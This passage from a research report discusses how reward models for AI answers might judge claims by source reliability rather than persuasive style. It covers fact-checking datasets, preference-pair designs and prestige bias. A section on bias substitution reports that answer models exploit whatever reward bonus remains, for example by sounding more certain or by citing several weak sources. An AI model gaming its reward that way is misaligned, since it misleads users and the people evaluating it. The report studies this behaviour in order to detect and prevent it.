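The method also worked fairly well on real sources. It estimated the reliability of two politicians at 0.175 and 0.539, while fact-checkers' figures were 0.165 and 0.606. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the checked figure was 0.738. The researchers warn that specialized subjects have fewer sources to compare. A more basic problem is that the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If many blogs copy the same mistake, it can win the vote and raise the weights of all those blogs.

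#### Ratings of news outlets

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset of claims on which web pages disagree. The team searched for web pages about 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages for 611 of them, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency repeated the claim, and the BBC quoted Pogba's denial.

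The researchers tried using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of outlets in three ways. They removed pages from outlets with low ratings, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking passages, or showed the model a description of each outlet alongside its text. They report that effective use of this information significantly improved fact-checking. The models in these tests judged claims rather than grading answers.

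#### What a grader would have to add

A grader that used such estimates would first have to link each claim in an answer to its sources, as citation checkers already do. It would have to get the estimates from outside the answer. It would also have to identify reports that rest on the same original evidence before adding up their weights.

Citations alone would still be one-sided, since the answer model chooses which sources to cite. The grader could run its own search, estimate how strongly all the evidence favors each claim, and use that to set the gap between two answers' scores, regardless of their prose style.

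### Training pairs that separate source from style

A reward model could learn part of this from preference pairs that vary the source and the style separately. The table shows a set of such pairs for the magnesium question. Each source's record would appear with the answer and would come from a database that the answer model can't edit.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Habit the pair discourages |
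|---|---|---|
| Cites the trial, plain prose | Cites the blog, plain prose | Ignoring the source |
| Cites the trial, persuasive prose | Cites the blog, plain prose | Penalizing good prose |
| Cites the trial, plain prose | Cites the blog, persuasive prose | Following style |
| Cites a little-known source with a good record | Cites a famous source with a poor record | Following prestige |
| Cites the trial | Makes the same claim with no source | Distrusting every source |

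The third pair, in which the plain answer has the better source, does the most to separate the two features. Suppose a reward model's score is

score = s × source + f × fluency

where source is 1 for the trial and 0 for the blog, and fluency is 1 for persuasive prose and 0 for plain. If every preferred answer in the training data has both the better source and the better prose, the data determine only s + f. A model with s = 2 and f = 0 fits them exactly as well as one with s = 0 and f = 2. The third pair tells these models apart. The model with s = 2 puts the plain answer 2 points ahead, and the one with f = 2 puts it 2 points behind.

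These pairs would teach a reward model which source to favor but not by how much. If the trial's answer were preferred every time, training could keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores, and the model would come to treat blogs as worthless. To teach the right discount, a developer could collect questions with known answers on which two sources disagree, and mark the correct answer as preferred. On the earlier assumptions, the trial would be right in about 94 of every 100 disagreements. The reward model would then train on some cases in which the blog was right, and a gap of about 2.7 points would fit the data best.

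None of the studies described here trained a reward model on pairs that match a persuasive answer based on a weak source with a plain answer based on a strong one. CSEG comes closest, because its examples include conflicts between sources of different authority and its researchers tried to remove tone as a clue.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even well-designed pairs might only lead the answer model to exploit a different bonus. Suppose it can gain 1 point by naming a famous journal and 0.8 points by sounding certain. If a developer removes the first bonus, sounding certain becomes the easiest way to gain points.

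Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in training in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO, with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same and would not have revealed the problem.

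They also proved that a fixed set of test answers can't rule this out. Their proof uses four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction, but a different answer model at the start of training. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another without improving the answers in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. Every score computed from the test data is identical in all four cases, and the difference appears only in the answers that the trained models produce.

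Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them worked. They recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different answer models, and then measuring the quality of the new answers and any changes in at least length, confidence and flattery.

HARVE's published tests and the main tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* use fixed pairs, so neither set meets this standard. The CSEG study did train an answer model and examine its new answers, but it tested only one model and reports neither that model's accuracy nor changes in its confidence. An answer model that earns points for citing independent sources might learn to cite two weak pages instead of one good one. Researchers could detect this by recording the number and quality of sources, as well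 as the label, throughout training.

### Learning prestige instead of accuracy

A reward model may also learn to recognize respected names without learning which sources are right. CSEG's adjudication instructions rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company statements and personal blogs. This is a sensible default, but training on it does little to teach a reward model to favor a careful blogger over an institution with a record of mistakes. The researchers describe their authority labels as a working convention.

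Human labels have the same weakness. CONFACT's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and they often trusted outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. If similar annotators chose the preferred responses in the training pairs, a reward model could learn to favor familiar names.

Reliability estimates based on checked claims are less vulnerable to prestige, but prestige can still affect them through the sources used to check the claims. Hwang, Park and colleagues checked claims from real sources against articles from Google News. A source that was right before the news outlets were would be rated less reliable, at least until the estimates were updated.

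To make prestige less useful during training, developers can invent sources and assign their names and track records at random, so that only the track records predict which answer wins. They can then test the reward model on sources it has never seen and swap the track records of a famous outlet and an unknown one. If the scores follow the names, the model has learned to favor prestige. A model whose scores follow the track records can discount an unreliable source, but only when someone has checked enough of that source's past claims to supply a record.
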